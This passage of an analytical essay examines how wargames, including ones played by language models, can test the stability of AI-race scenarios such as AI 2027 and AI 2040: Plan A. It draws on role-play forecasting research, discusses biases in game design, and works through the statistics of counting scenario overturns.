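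Adl and Williams also used the models' moves to estimate how much weight each model gave to material gain, fairness, norms and keeping commitments. Such estimates could help an organiser choose a model for a role. They can't replace an auditor's evidence about what Washington or Beijing wants, because they describe the model playing the role. In these estimates, Chinese models weighed power differently from Western ones, so the organiser should check whether Plan A's result changes when a Chinese model plays China.

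A replay of *AI 2027* would face a problem similar to that of the Napoleonic games. Recent models may have read the scenario and the arguments about it, and could repeat the plot instead of responding to their incentives. League and Dawson propose studying recitation by starting from the historical record and changing it a little at a time. An organiser could do the same with *AI 2027*, for example by lengthening OpenBrain's lead from two months to four and then eight, to see whether the players take the change into account.

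### Cheap play and the demand for a safety case

The main argument for using models despite these problems is that they make wargames cheaper and faster to run. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* calls today's wargames costly and opaque, and argues that cheaper tools would bring more people and ideas into debates on foreign policy. League and Dawson estimate that models allow hundreds of runs in hours, compared with dozens over months for human games. Organisers also don't have to schedule 12 busy people for the same afternoon. They can change one fact, such as whether inspectors found a hidden data centre, and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with people because they remember the last game or arrive in a different mood.

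More runs of a wargame give a more precise estimate of how often it ends in war, but not necessarily a more accurate one. If 14 of 20 runs end in war, the model's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If 700 of 1,000 do, the range narrows to between 67% and 73%. But this is still the rate for one model with one set of prompts, and if that model is too aggressive, more runs won't correct the bias.

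In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin and Riedl (2026) argue that no wargame using language models should inform planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. This is a structured argument that the system is safe for that use, backed by evidence that outsiders can check. Matlin and Riedl don't think ordinary benchmarks can supply this evidence. Part of the danger is that a model's text may decide both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the simulated world.

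They name five ways such games can fail. For each, the table gives an invented example from a replay of Plan A and a possible check.

| Failure mode | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision laundering** | Officials who already oppose the treaty cite the game as independent proof that China would cheat | Publish the prompts and the planned analysis before the first run |
| **Adjudication opacity** | The adjudicator decides that inspectors missed a covert project, and nobody can tell why | Set the odds of detection in advance and roll for them |
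| **Role collapse** | The American and Chinese players both begin to reason like the same polite assistant | Remove the names and see whether experts can tell the players apart |
| **Escalation-through-adjudication** | Both sides choose restraint, and the adjudicator writes in a naval clash | Count conflicts in the players' plans separately from conflicts in the results |
| **Failure of strategic imagination** | No player thinks of renting computers in a country outside the treaty | Let people and other models propose extra moves |

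Some of these problems have already appeared in milder forms. The experts in the Arctic exercise couldn't tell why the model had chosen its moves. In an early trial of the CIA's game, assistants with supposedly personalised characters behaved surprisingly alike. The adjudicator may have caused the single war between two dovish leaders in Snow Globe, since both had instructions to avoid war at all costs.

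Matlin and Riedl would for now use open-ended games only to stress-test AI systems that might influence decisions. This limit seems right for claims about how often a treaty would fail, because they depend on the model playing and adjudicating realistically. The limit is stricter than necessary when the organiser only wants ideas for profitable deviations, since a person can check each idea on paper and a bad one wastes only a few minutes. Three-quarters of those who answered the survey after the CIA's game said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered.

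If the models find no way to break the treaty, it may still be unstable, because they may have missed one. An organiser could ask several models to break Plan A in as many ways as they can, discard the moves that fail an audit, and give the rest to the people who play China in the next tabletop exercise.

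## How well role-play predicts real decisions

Comparing language models with human players can show whether the models play as people do, but not whether people in a wargame choose as real leaders would. Nobody can yet check an exercise about superintelligence against what governments did. Researchers can instead have people role-play real conflicts without telling them the outcome, and count how often the players reach the decision that the real parties made.

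### Three ways to forecast a conflict

Kesten Green compared role-play with two other forecasting methods in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002). He used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, such as a nurses' pay dispute and a protest by Dutch artists over government support. All participants received the same descriptions and chose from the same short list of possible decisions.

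In the first method, unaided judgement, 290 people read about a conflict and picked the decision they thought most likely. In the second, 21 game theorists did the same by email, knowing that Green wanted to test game theory. In the third, 933 people, mostly students, acted out the conflicts in groups. Each player received one role and adopted it before reading about the conflict. In the nurses' dispute, each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator, who put on name badges and negotiated for up to about an hour. Each group's decision counted as one forecast. If time ran out, the players recorded the decision they thought they would have reached.

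Forecasts from role-play matched the real decision 64% of the time, compared with 37% for game theorists and 28% for unaided judgement. Picking at random from the lists would have matched it 27% of the time. Green averaged these results across conflicts, weighting each conflict equally.

Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, dropped one of the six conflicts, about a drug company, because all the players sat on the same board and had no other party to interact with. Game theorists had their best result on that conflict, with 84% of forecasts correct. Green also added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast before. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the combined set.

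| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dutch artists against their government** | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| **American football players against team owners** | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| **Appliance maker seeking to sell through supermarkets** | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| **Takeover battle between telephone companies** | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| **Managers divided over a steel investment** | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
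| **Employee's grievance about her pay grade** | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| **Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975** | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| **Nurses' pay dispute** | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists did no better than students using unaided judgement. Including the drug company would raise the game theorists' average to 37%, still far below 63% for role-play. Before talks about the research, Green and a colleague asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate each method would be. Respondents expected game theorists to do better, with a median guess of 50%, compared with 40% for role-play.

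Role-play was much more reliable when Green used the most common decision among all the groups that played a conflict. That decision was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was correct for three. This is another reason to repeat an AI exercise before trusting its ending.

Only one of these conflicts, between Iraq and Syria, resembles a race between states. The two countries were massing troops on their border after Syria began filling a reservoir and reduced the flow of water to Iraq. Nine of ten role-plays predicted the result, as did six of eight game theorists, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The evidence that role-play predicts better than game theorists comes mainly from disputes over pay and business.

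### Thinking about a role and playing it

Experts who want to predict an opponent's decisions are often told to imagine themselves in the opponent's position. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested this advice on nine conflicts (this is J. Scott Armstrong, not the Armstrong of the AI race model). Participants read about the roles in a conflict, considered what each party would prefer and judged how likely it was to happen. They did not act out the roles.

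A group of 103 students tried to predict the decisions made in nine real conflicts by thinking through each party's point of view, and they were right 33% of the time. Using the same method, 27 naval postgraduates, whom the researchers counted as experts, were right 31% of the time, compared with 28% for chance. When groups of novices role-played the same conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

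An incentive audit resembles role thinking, because one person works through what every actor wants, knows and can do, while a tabletop exercise resembles role-play. If the findings on role thinking and role-play also apply to these methods, an auditor's prediction that China would keep the deal in *AI 2040: Plan A* is little better than a guess, and people playing the two governments would forecast the outcome more accurately.

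An audit only has to find a better move that the scenario's author overlooked, not predict what anyone will do. Role-players may also predict a decision correctly because they make the same mistake as the real parties, in which case the decision was not a best response. Green's experiments are evidence that exercises are better at showing what actors would do, but they didn't test which method finds more profitable deviations.

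Green and Armstrong think that role thinking fails because people can't work out how several parties will affect one another without experiencing it. Before the New Zealand government split up the state's electricity generating business, executives at the electricity company Contact Energy played the managers of rival generators. They behaved so differently in these roles from how they expected rivals to behave that they ignored the results. A manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future". A scenario's author may also be tempted to dismiss an exercise that contradicts their expectations, but one success doesn't show how often such surprising results are right.

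*Role Thinking* (2014), a blog post about the study, points out that the role thinkers worked alone while the role-players worked in groups. Discussion, rather than acting, may have made the role-players more accurate. Green and Armstrong assumed that groups of role thinkers would do little better than individuals, who had barely beaten chance. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a Victoria University of Wellington thesis that covers these and other experiments, partly supports this assumption, because collaboration didn't appear to affect accuracy. A direct test would give a group all the roles and ask it to agree on a forecast without acting. This would also show whether a team of auditors is likely to predict better than a single auditor.

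The thesis also describes an easier way for auditors to improve their predictions. Experts who systematically compared each conflict with similar ones whose results they knew were right 45% of the time, while experts without a formal method were right about a third of the time. An auditor of Plan A could do the same with past arms treaties, listing how each one ended before judging whether Plan A's treaty would last.

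### The critics and the replies

Six commentaries accompanied the first paper, according to Green's *Curriculum Vitae*. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green replied that the commentators' concerns did not threaten the case for preferring role-play. Armstrong's commentary, *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), went further, arguing that the design favoured the game theorists, so role-play's real advantage was probably larger. But Armstrong wasn't a neutral judge, since three-quarters of the role-plays in the first paper came from research he had done or summarised.

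Two of the other commentaries suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. In response, Green added three conflicts in 2005. Game theorists averaged 39% accuracy on these, compared with 26% on the earlier five, while role-play averaged 63% on the new conflicts.

Critics can also object that the game theorists weren't really using game theory. They spent about 40 minutes on each conflict in the first study, and some of those who declined to take part said they lacked the information to build a model or that prediction wasn't what game theory was for. Green had economics students read the game theorists' descriptions of their reasoning and rate how far each forecaster had applied game theory, from 0 to 10. The average was 2.2. Forecasts whose descriptions showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48% of the time, against 33% for the rest, but this difference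 may be due to chance.

Green replied that the game theorists knew what he was testing and were free to use any tools they thought would help. Those who had more experience or spent longer were no more accurate. He accepts, though, that there is no evidence they built formal models. The experiments therefore tested game theorists' opinions, and we can't infer from their poor results how well an analyst would do by drawing a game tree and working out the payoffs, as Gan did for a US-China pause.

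Another weakness is the small number of conflicts. Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight, which would happen only 1 time in 256 if each method were equally likely to win each conflict. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the eight may not represent conflicts in general. Green concedes this, and says he may have ended up with conflicts that don't suit game theory because he chose ones that were easy to find information about.

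For six of the eight conflicts, researchers wrote the short list of possible decisions after the conflict had ended, so knowing the result might have influenced which options they included. This is unlikely to explain the gap between methods, because everyone chose from the same list, but it could have made all the methods look more accurate. Role-play also did well on the two conflicts whose lists were written before the conflict ended, with accuracies of 60% and 82%.

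Players also chose from the lists instead of having to think of options themselves. In an open-ended AI exercise, a player might choose a move that no researcher would have listed, so the 62% doesn't apply directly. Scoring a choice from a list as right or wrong also gives no credit for forecasts that are nearly right, so Green had five people rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. Role-play scored 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1.

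Using students as players seems to have done little harm to accuracy. For the steel investment, Green gave eight groups a chairman who was a "natural leader" and put people with quantitative skills in the financial and planning roles. Five of those groups predicted the real decision, as did five of the nine groups not cast this way. Two other groups, made up of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators, played the nurses' dispute. Neither reached an agreement in time, but both named the correct decision when asked how the dispute would have ended. These groups are too few to show that experience never helps, and students can readily understand pay and investment.

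### Futures without a precedent

A scenario usually depends on several decisions, while each of Green's role-plays had to predict only one. If role-play had a 62% chance of getting each of five decisions right, independently of the others, it would get all five right only 9% of the time. Repeating each step and taking the most common decision might raise that to 51%, based on the seven-in-eight rate from Green's experiments. RAND's repeated crises are closer to what Green tested than a single afternoon's play through two years of *AI 2027* is.

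The players in these experiments also had good briefings, written by people who knew about the conflicts. For the nurses' dispute, the union's and management's own negotiators helped. The organiser of a wargame about AI can't interview the Chinese leader who would decide in 2035 whether to keep a treaty, and so has to guess at that leader's goals. If the guess is wrong, players can follow their briefing perfectly and still get the decision wrong.

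Role-play may still help. The students had never run a steelworks or led a union, so their accuracy didn't depend on experience of the role. Perhaps it was enough that they knew how people react to an insult, a deadline or a stubborn colleague. Presidents and chief executives arguing about superintelligence react to these things too. An earlier review, Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001), found that the method works best when two parties in conflict respond to large changes. Talks between Washington and Beijing over a pause fit that description better than a game with a dozen roles does.

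Role-play is much weaker evidence about an advanced AI's decisions than about a person's. The player can't rely on shared human reactions, because the AI may not have them, and no real decisions by such a system exist to compare with the player's choices. An exercise can therefore be fair evidence about whether a frightened president would sign a treaty but very poor evidence about what Agent-4 would do next. If the president's choice depends on Agent-4's move, the exercise is also weaker evidence about the president.

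Researchers could use language models to repeat Green's comparison on many more conflicts for little money. They would ask one model to predict a conflict's outcome after considering every side, as in role thinking, and then have several copies negotiate, each given only its own role. If the negotiations predicted outcomes no more accurately than the single model, that would remove one of the main reasons for giving each actor in an automated wargame its own player. The test would need conflicts other than Green's, because he put his descriptions online more than 20 years ago and published the results, so the models may have trained on them.

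AI exercises with human players need the same kind of test. Green called for more research on conflicts that are still unresolved, and AI policy now has many. An organiser could have ten groups play out a decision that a government will make within months, such as whether to restrict a new model, and publish the most common result before the government decides. Comparing 20 or 30 such predictions with the actual decisions would show whether role-play predicts choices about AI as well as it predicted pay disputes, at least while humans still make those choices.

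## Biases in wargames and how much a result should count

Green's accuracy figures are averages over many role-plays, so they don't help much in deciding how far to trust a particular AI exercise. An auditor also has to ask what the exercise could show, and what besides the actors' incentives might have produced the result.

### What a game can be evidence of

If the player representing China cheats in a replay of *AI 2040: Plan A* and wins the race, the player has found a possible move. The result is also evidence that this person, with this briefing and these rules, preferred cheating to complying. It is much weaker evidence that China's leaders would cheat, as is also the case when language models play. Biases in the game matter most for this inference about China's leaders.

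Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, defend wargames for their "ecological validity", the extent to which people behave in a test as they would in the real world. Tecott (2022), of the US Naval War College, summarises their four reasons in *Article Review 157*: games absorb players more than surveys do, they can use senior officials, players respond to one another, and players face the consequences of their own decisions. Tecott replies that a game can be more realistic than a survey and still not be realistic enough to support claims about real leaders.

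The economist Thomas Schelling, who designed crisis games for the US government, gave a reason for playing that doesn't depend on realism. People can't list the things that would never occur to them, however hard they think, but an opponent may think of what an auditor working alone would miss. A book excerpt from Macmillan describes how think tanks used Cold War crisis games to discover dynamics that nobody had thought of, because they didn't script the play tightly.

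If a lone auditor has a 10% chance of thinking of a certain deviation, and each player in a wargame independently has the same chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten players will think of it. Ten auditors who pooled their lists would do just as well. But in a wargame, each surprising move also puts the other players in a situation that no auditor would have thought to examine.

### Games that teach or explore

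Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming, distinguishes four purposes of policy games (described in Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri's 2024 preprint on Intelligence Rising). System exploration games draw out how experts think a problem works. Alternative conditions games compare the decisions players make when the situation is changed. Innovation games are for finding new options, and evaluation games are for judging how well a given option would do. Testing whether a scenario is stable is a kind of evaluation.

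Few organisers have built AI exercises for that purpose. Intelligence Rising's designers call it "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes", RAND wants to prepare officials, and the AI Futures Project uses its game to explore what might follow from its forecast. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* proposes a large role-play as a "field-building" project, to help the AI safety community grow. Sentient Futures' exercise in Warsaw comes closest to evaluation, because it tried out existing campaign methods. The AI Futures Project compared alternative conditions, a cautious America and a cautious China, but ran only one game of each.

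A teacher might reasonably let covert projects succeed more often than they really would, so that students take cheating seriously. The same choice would make the result of a test of Plan A worthless. Bartels also warns that a game can strongly reinforce wrong lessons in role-players.

### How the biases work

The designers of AI exercises often also judge the moves and report the results. Tecott writes that adjudicators work under time pressure and "in a black box", and sometimes steer a game where they want it to go without admitting it. According to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, organisations have changed the rules of games to influence the results. Even an honest adjudicator must rely on an unstated theory of how the world works. In *Wargaming Research*, David Banks calls it "a strong assumption" that such theories are sound.

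This bias pushes results towards what the organisers already expected. A group that runs exercises because it fears an AI race will probably see too many disasters in them. If the same group has written a treaty that it wants governments to sign, it may see too few defections.

Recruiting players from one community has a similar effect. People who believe that superintelligence would bring decisive military power tend to play presidents who believe it too and who will race or attack sooner. People who mostly fear an AI takeover will agree to a pause more readily. Repeating the game doesn't reveal this bias if every new group shares the same beliefs.

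Victory conditions can make it rational to hurt a rival. A strike that takes 2 points from the attacker and 5 from the victim raises the attacker's score by 3 if players are scored on their lead over the other side, but lowers it by 2 if they are scored only on their own points. Scoring by lead makes treaties look less stable than they are, and the winning conditions of Intelligence Rising may have had this effect.

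*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) reports on SIGNAL, an online game for three players that uses relative scores. Each player runs an invented country, and two of the three countries have nuclear weapons. Over five rounds, players compete to build the most, gather the most resources and lose the least territory. Reddie and Goldblum intended the scoring to create competition without forcing anyone to fight. Their statistical results imply that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73% of 425 games. They didn't try cooperative scoring, so it is hard to tell how much of the nuclear use the scoring caused.

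A half-hour turn favours attacks over treaties, because one player can order an attack in a sentence but several have to settle a treaty's terms. Short games also leave out the months that real governments take to pass laws and move troops, which makes emergency measures look easier than they are.

Little of the nuclear use in SIGNAL seems to come from players exploiting a known last round, after which nobody can retaliate. When Reddie and Goldblum left out the final round, the share of games with nuclear use fell from about 73% to 63%. But a fifth round only as dangerous as each of the first four would have brought the share back up to about 71%, close to the actual figure.

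The effect of low stakes is harder to predict. Players may take risks that would terrify a real president, because nobody dies if the gamble fails. But sacrifices are also easier to make in a game. A player can hand over half the country's computing power for the good of humanity without having to face voters, generals and shareholders, as a real leader would. Low stakes can therefore produce both too many wars and too many generous treaties. Some officials have still found games realistic. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon aide John McNaughton remarked on "how realistic Schelling's games are", having taken part in them a few months earlier.

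A busy facilitator can't judge clever moves properly. If ten players each submit two actions and the facilitator has ten minutes to resolve them, each action gets 30 seconds. That may be enough for a cyberattack, which the facilitator has seen many times, but not for an elaborate scheme to corrupt the design of a rival's chips. The facilitator will probably let the scheme fail or give it a small effect. The game then understates the danger from unusual deviations, which are the ones an audit is most likely to have missed.

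Players and organisers may also want excitement. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes The Endgame, a live event in Berkeley for about 40 players that is part wargame and part role-playing game. People who give up an evening for such an event may not want to spend it on uneventful inspections. If nobody has broken the treaty by the third turn, a bored player may break it, or the facilitator may invent a crisis. This biases games towards upheaval, so a quiet ending is more informative than a dramatic one.

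### Do officials play differently?

The best evidence on how much the players matter comes from games about nuclear war. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied declassified records of Cold War games and found that the senior American officials who played were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports that the records cover 26 games between 1958 and 1972. Players mentioned fear of retaliation in 12 games, the lack of military need in nine, damage to America's reputation in eight and ethical reasons in only three.

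The officials were also much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. If the same difference exists for AI, exercises with students will contain too many attacks on data centres. But the difference might apply only to nuclear weapons, because officials had thought about nuclear retaliation for years and may have no comparable fear of training a powerful AI system.

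Reddie and Goldblum found no significant difference in nuclear use between games with more and fewer players who had a college degree, knowledge of nuclear issues or a background in national security. This doesn't really contradict Pauly, because someone who has worked in national security has not necessarily advised a president. Reddie and Goldblum also recruited some of their players from a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

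The form of the game may matter as much as the players. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that in the 1950s, games run by RAND's mathematicians soon turned nuclear, while players in the more immersive games run by its social scientists showed restraint. The two sets of games had different players and different rules, so we can't separate the effects of each. An abstract AI game with points might produce more attacks than a role-play in which someone has to explain the attack to a colleague.

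A result that goes against a game's bias deserves more weight. The designers of DETEX, one of the games in Pauly's collection, tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as possible, yet the players couldn't see how using them would deter further attack. This is stronger evidence of reluctance than restraint in a game where nuclear weapons would have been useless. Ludvik complains that readers often can't tell whether the weapons would have been useful, because Pauly's appendix describes most crises in a few words, such as "Poland crisis". Similarly, an AI exercise in which nobody attacks a data centre shows little unless its organisers explain why an attack would have been tempting.

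### How far one result should move an estimate

The Hoover Institution holds that wargames don't predict what will happen in a crisis but can show how and why an outcome came about. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues take a similar view. Tecott thinks they understate the method's value, because a game that reveals what causes a decision should also help to forecast it, at least as a probability. In Tecott's view, a single game can't support a confident prediction, but repeated plays of a well-designed game should change researchers' estimates.

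How much a result should change confidence in a scenario depends on how often the exercise would give the same result if the scenario were stable. A run overturns a scenario if an actor pursuing its assigned goals departs from the course the author wrote and the intended outcome fails. Suppose that exercises overturn unstable scenarios 80% of the time and, because of the biases, also overturn stable ones 40% of the time. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

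If one run of a wargame overturns 80% of unstable scenarios and 40% of stable ones, then running it once on each of 100 scenarios, half of them unstable, would overturn 40 unstable scenarios and 20 stable ones. Since 40 of the 60 overturned scenarios are unstable, an auditor who began with even odds should put the chance that an overturned scenario is unstable at 67%. The ratio of the two rates, 80/40 = 2, is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds of 1:1 by it gives 2:1.

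The table keeps the rate for unstable scenarios at 80% and changes how often a stable scenario fails.

| How often the exercise overturns a stable scenario | Chance of instability after one overturn | Chance of instability if the outcome survives |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 89% | 18% |
| **40%** | 67% | 25% |
| **70%** | 53% | 40% |

If the game overturns 70% of stable scenarios, an overturn provides almost no evidence of instability, because the game overturns most scenarios whether or not they are stable. If it overturns 40% of them, survival changes the estimate more than an overturn does. Survival multiplies the odds of instability by 20/60, or one third, while an overturn only doubles them. A report of an exercise should therefore include the runs in which the scenario survived.

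### Why repeated runs can't simply be multiplied

If five runs were independent, five overturns would multiply the odds of instability by 2⁵ = 32, raising its probability from 50% to 97%. But runs usually share a facilitator, rules and a pool of players, and a bias in any of these affects every run.

Suppose that one facilitator in five is so harsh that every scenario fails. The other four are fair, and under them unstable scenarios fail 75% of the time and stable ones 25%. For a single run with a facilitator chosen at random, this gives the same rates as before, 80% and 40%. After n overturns in a row under one facilitator, the likelihood ratio is

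`(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75ⁿ) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25ⁿ)`

It is 1.9 for five overturns, slightly less than for one. A long unbroken run of overturns is better evidence of a harsh facilitator than of an unstable scenario.

| Record | Chance of instability, same facilitator throughout | Chance of instability, new facilitator each time |
|---|---|---|
| **1 overturn in 1 run** | 67% | 67% |
| **5 in 5** | 66% | 97% |
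| **10 in 10** | 55% | 99.9% |
| **4 in 5** | 96% | 84% |

If one facilitator runs a game five times, four failures are much stronger evidence against a plan than five. The one survival shows that the facilitator can let a plan succeed, which makes the four failures believable. Real facilitators don't divide neatly into those who can let a plan succeed and those who can't, but an unbroken record of the same result should still make an auditor suspicious. Every game run by the AI Futures Project includes cyberattacks, and no team in Intelligence Rising delayed its most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns. Both findings may be right, but each comes from one format with few facilitators.

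Changing the facilitator helps only with the facilitator's own bias. If five facilitators use the same rules, and those rules reward the winner of the race, their results are still not independent.

### Remedies and their costs

An outside adjudicator, with no stake in the scenario, would reduce the designers' influence. But the adjudicator would have to learn the rules and know enough about AI to judge whether a covert project would work, and few people do. SIGNAL needs no adjudicator because its rules settle every result, but players can do only what the rules allow, which removes much of the surprise that Schelling valued. Tecott suggests a compromise in which adjudicators draw on models of military operations instead of rough guesses. An organiser testing Plan A could prepare similar estimates of how long a sprint to superintelligence would take, and let players attempt anything.

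An organiser could test whether a result depends on one community's beliefs by giving the same crisis to diplomats, military officers, business executives and AI researchers. If every group breaks the treaty, shared reading is a less likely explanation. Senior officials are the hardest to recruit, and they rarely have time for a second run.

A control version is the same game with one thing changed. Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2018 that wargames should follow experimental principles in this way. In 209 games of SIGNAL, the nuclear powers had only large weapons, and in another 216 they also had smaller or more specialised ones. The extra weapons made no detectable difference to whether anyone used a nuclear weapon, but in a survey on the same question they made escalation significantly more likely. People who read about a crisis therefore responded differently from people who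 played it, much as Green's role thinkers and role-players did.

Organisers of AI exercises could run Plan A with and without the threat to destroy data centres, or with and without a prize for winning. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* used a wargame to study whether a new technology's uncertain effects make states more cautious or more aggressive, and AI exercises could ask the same question. To measure how often a format makes stable scenarios look unstable, organisers could include a scenario whose intended outcome is already known to be an equilibrium.

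Comparing a wargame with a control version takes many games. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between overturn rates of 80% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level, an organiser needs about 23 games of each version. If each game has ten players and lasts four hours, that requires 460 people and 1,840 hours of their time. By comparison, the study of Intelligence Rising covered 43 games over almost four years. Distinguishing 50% from 40% would take nearly 400 games of each version, which is practical only online or with language models as players, and their choices may not resemble those of people.

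Recording the players' reasons takes less work. Pauly could study nuclear restraint decades later because officials had discussed their decisions after each game and somebody had kept the records. In AI exercises, the facilitator could ask each player to write down why they made a move before learning what the others did. This would help separate moves that respond to an incentive in the scenario, such as invading Taiwan "because China needs the chips", from moves that respond to the game itself, such as invading "to stop Anna winning".

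Researchers may disagree about how to interpret what players wrote. Ludvik finds roughly a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. In one game, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons and also worried about escalation. Pauly classified their reason only as fear of retaliation, though it also fits the category of no military need. Having two people classify the reasons separately would expose such cases but would double the work. Officials may also speak less freely if they know their words will be published.

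An organiser who cannot do any of this can still treat the result as a hypothesis and test it by other means, as *Adding Shots on Target* (Bartels, 2017) recommends. For example, if China hides a project among rented computers abroad in one game, researchers could look for similar conduct in China's past, read its published doctrine and ask a wider group of experts whether the plan makes sense. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* recommends games for testing whether a plan is feasible and finding its weak points, but recommends other methods for anyone who wants a number.

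## How often exercises overturn the author's intended outcome

If auditors knew how often AI exercises overturn scenarios in general, they could judge a failed run much better. Measuring that rate requires a definition of "overturn" strict enough that two people reading the record of the same game would agree on whether one occurred.

### What counts as an overturn

Overturns can be counted only if the scenario's author writes down the intended outcome before the first game. Otherwise, the author can decide afterwards that the result was close enough. Once the players have pursued their assigned goals, someone other than the author decides whether the game ended as intended.

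An exercise overturns the intended outcome when an actor prevents that outcome by leaving the author's course to serve its own goals. Suppose the registered outcome for *AI 2040: Plan A* is that the pause lasts until 2040 and nobody builds superintelligence before then. The United States would overturn it by sprinting to superintelligence in 2036, even if everyone had followed the plot until then. If China signed two years late but the pause still lasted, only the path would have changed. A treaty that fails because of an unlucky dice roll doesn't count, nor does one that a player breaks out of boredom. The person scoring the game should rule on the player's motive before learning how the game ended, to avoid excusing inconvenient results.

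The overturn rate also depends on how much detail the author registers. If an outcome has five parts and each occurs independently in 80% of games, all five occur together in only 33%, so the overturn rate is 67%. If the author had registered only one of those parts, the rate would be 20%. Rates for two scenarios are therefore comparable only if their registered outcomes are about equally specific. *AI 2027* has two endings, so its rate would also depend on which one its authors registered.

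Even a count of zero concessions can depend on how a concession is defined. Payne counted none in his 21 games between language models, but Tom's Guide's *We're doomed* quotes him as saying that the models "would reduce violence levels". If those reductions counted as concessions, the total would be above zero.

### What existing exercises allow one to count

Nobody appears to have published how often exercises overturn the intended outcome of an AI scenario. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, earlier wargames about AI and military escalation were illustrative, designed "more for gaining perspective than for evaluating strategy".

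| Exercise | What one can count | Out of | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence Rising** | Teams that delayed the most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns: 0 | 43 games | An intended outcome; the number of treaties signed and broken |
| **AI Futures Project's usual game** | Games with cyberattacks: all | More than 30 games | How each game ended |
| **The same project's game with a cautious America** | Pauses that held: 1 | 1 game | A registered outcome; repeat games |
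| **The same project's game with a cautious China** | Pauses agreed: 0 | 1 game | A registered outcome; repeat games |
| **RAND's Robot Insurgency** | Groups that wanted China's help against the rogue AI: 4 | 4 groups | China's reply; each group's final recommendation |
| **Shamir and colleagues' European exercise** | Sessions in which the same six issues dominated discussion: 3 | 3 sessions | What each cabinet decided |
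| **Sentient Futures' animal-welfare game** | Runs that ended with the great powers escalating: 2 | 2 runs | An intended outcome |

The game with a cautious America comes closest to testing *Plan A*. But a plan that players would overturn in 95% of games still has a 5% chance of surviving any single game.

Combining the exercises would not produce a rate either. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, imagines two naval games in which players lose several ships of the same type. The losses are not equally good evidence that the ship is vulnerable, because one game was designed to test the ship and modelled its defences carefully, while the other was about command and control. AI exercises differ just as much. An invasion of Taiwan in Intelligence Rising may earn points that don't exist in the AI 2027 game.

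Rubel also describes a military organisation that gave findings more weight the more often they came up in different games. The same senior experts attended one game after another and repeated their opinions, so the organisation counted those opinions several times.

### Zero in 43 games

The 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed seem to rule out any scenario in which the leading developer voluntarily waits. If p is the chance that a game includes such a delay, the chance of seeing none in 43 independent games is (1 − p)⁴³. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, known as the 95% upper bound:

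`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/43) ≈ 0.067`

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 7%. Dividing 3 by the number of games gives nearly the same answer.

But the games weren't independent, because the same three people facilitated all of them. Statisticians measure how alike such games are with the within-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if games with the same facilitator are no more alike than other games, and 1 if they always give the same result. If each facilitator runs m of the n games, the record is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent games:

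`n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]`

If the three facilitators ran equal shares, about 14.3 games each, and ρ is 0.2, the 43 games are equivalent to about 12 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 23%. Nobody has measured ρ for these games, so the table uses several values.

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective number of games | Upper bound on the rate of delays |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 43 | 7% |
| **0.05** | 26 | 11% |
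| **0.2** | 12 | 23% |
| **1** | 3 | 63% |

Running more games with the same three facilitators would help little. If ρ is 0.2, each facilitator can contribute the equivalent of at most five independent games, for a total of 15. The upper bound would stay above 18% even if they ran a thousand games and none produced a delay.

The 43 games are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the facilitators didn't ask about waiting in every game and filled in a form after only 17. Counting only those 17 would give an upper bound of 16%, or 29% if ρ is 0.2.

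A move may also have a count of zero because no player thought of it. When a reader suggested several strategies that *AI 2027* leaves out, someone from the project agreed they were plausible but said none had come up in its wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination.

Unanimous results from a handful of games are even weaker evidence. All four of RAND's groups wanted to work with China, but by the same calculation, that result is compatible with a rate as low as 47% among such groups.

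### The Japanese games before Midway

Organisers sometimes cancel a game's result when their plan fails. The most famous example is from May 1942, when senior Japanese naval officers spent four days aboard the battleship *Yamato* playing through their plan to capture Midway, an American base in the Pacific. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, chief of staff to the fleet's commander, ran the game.

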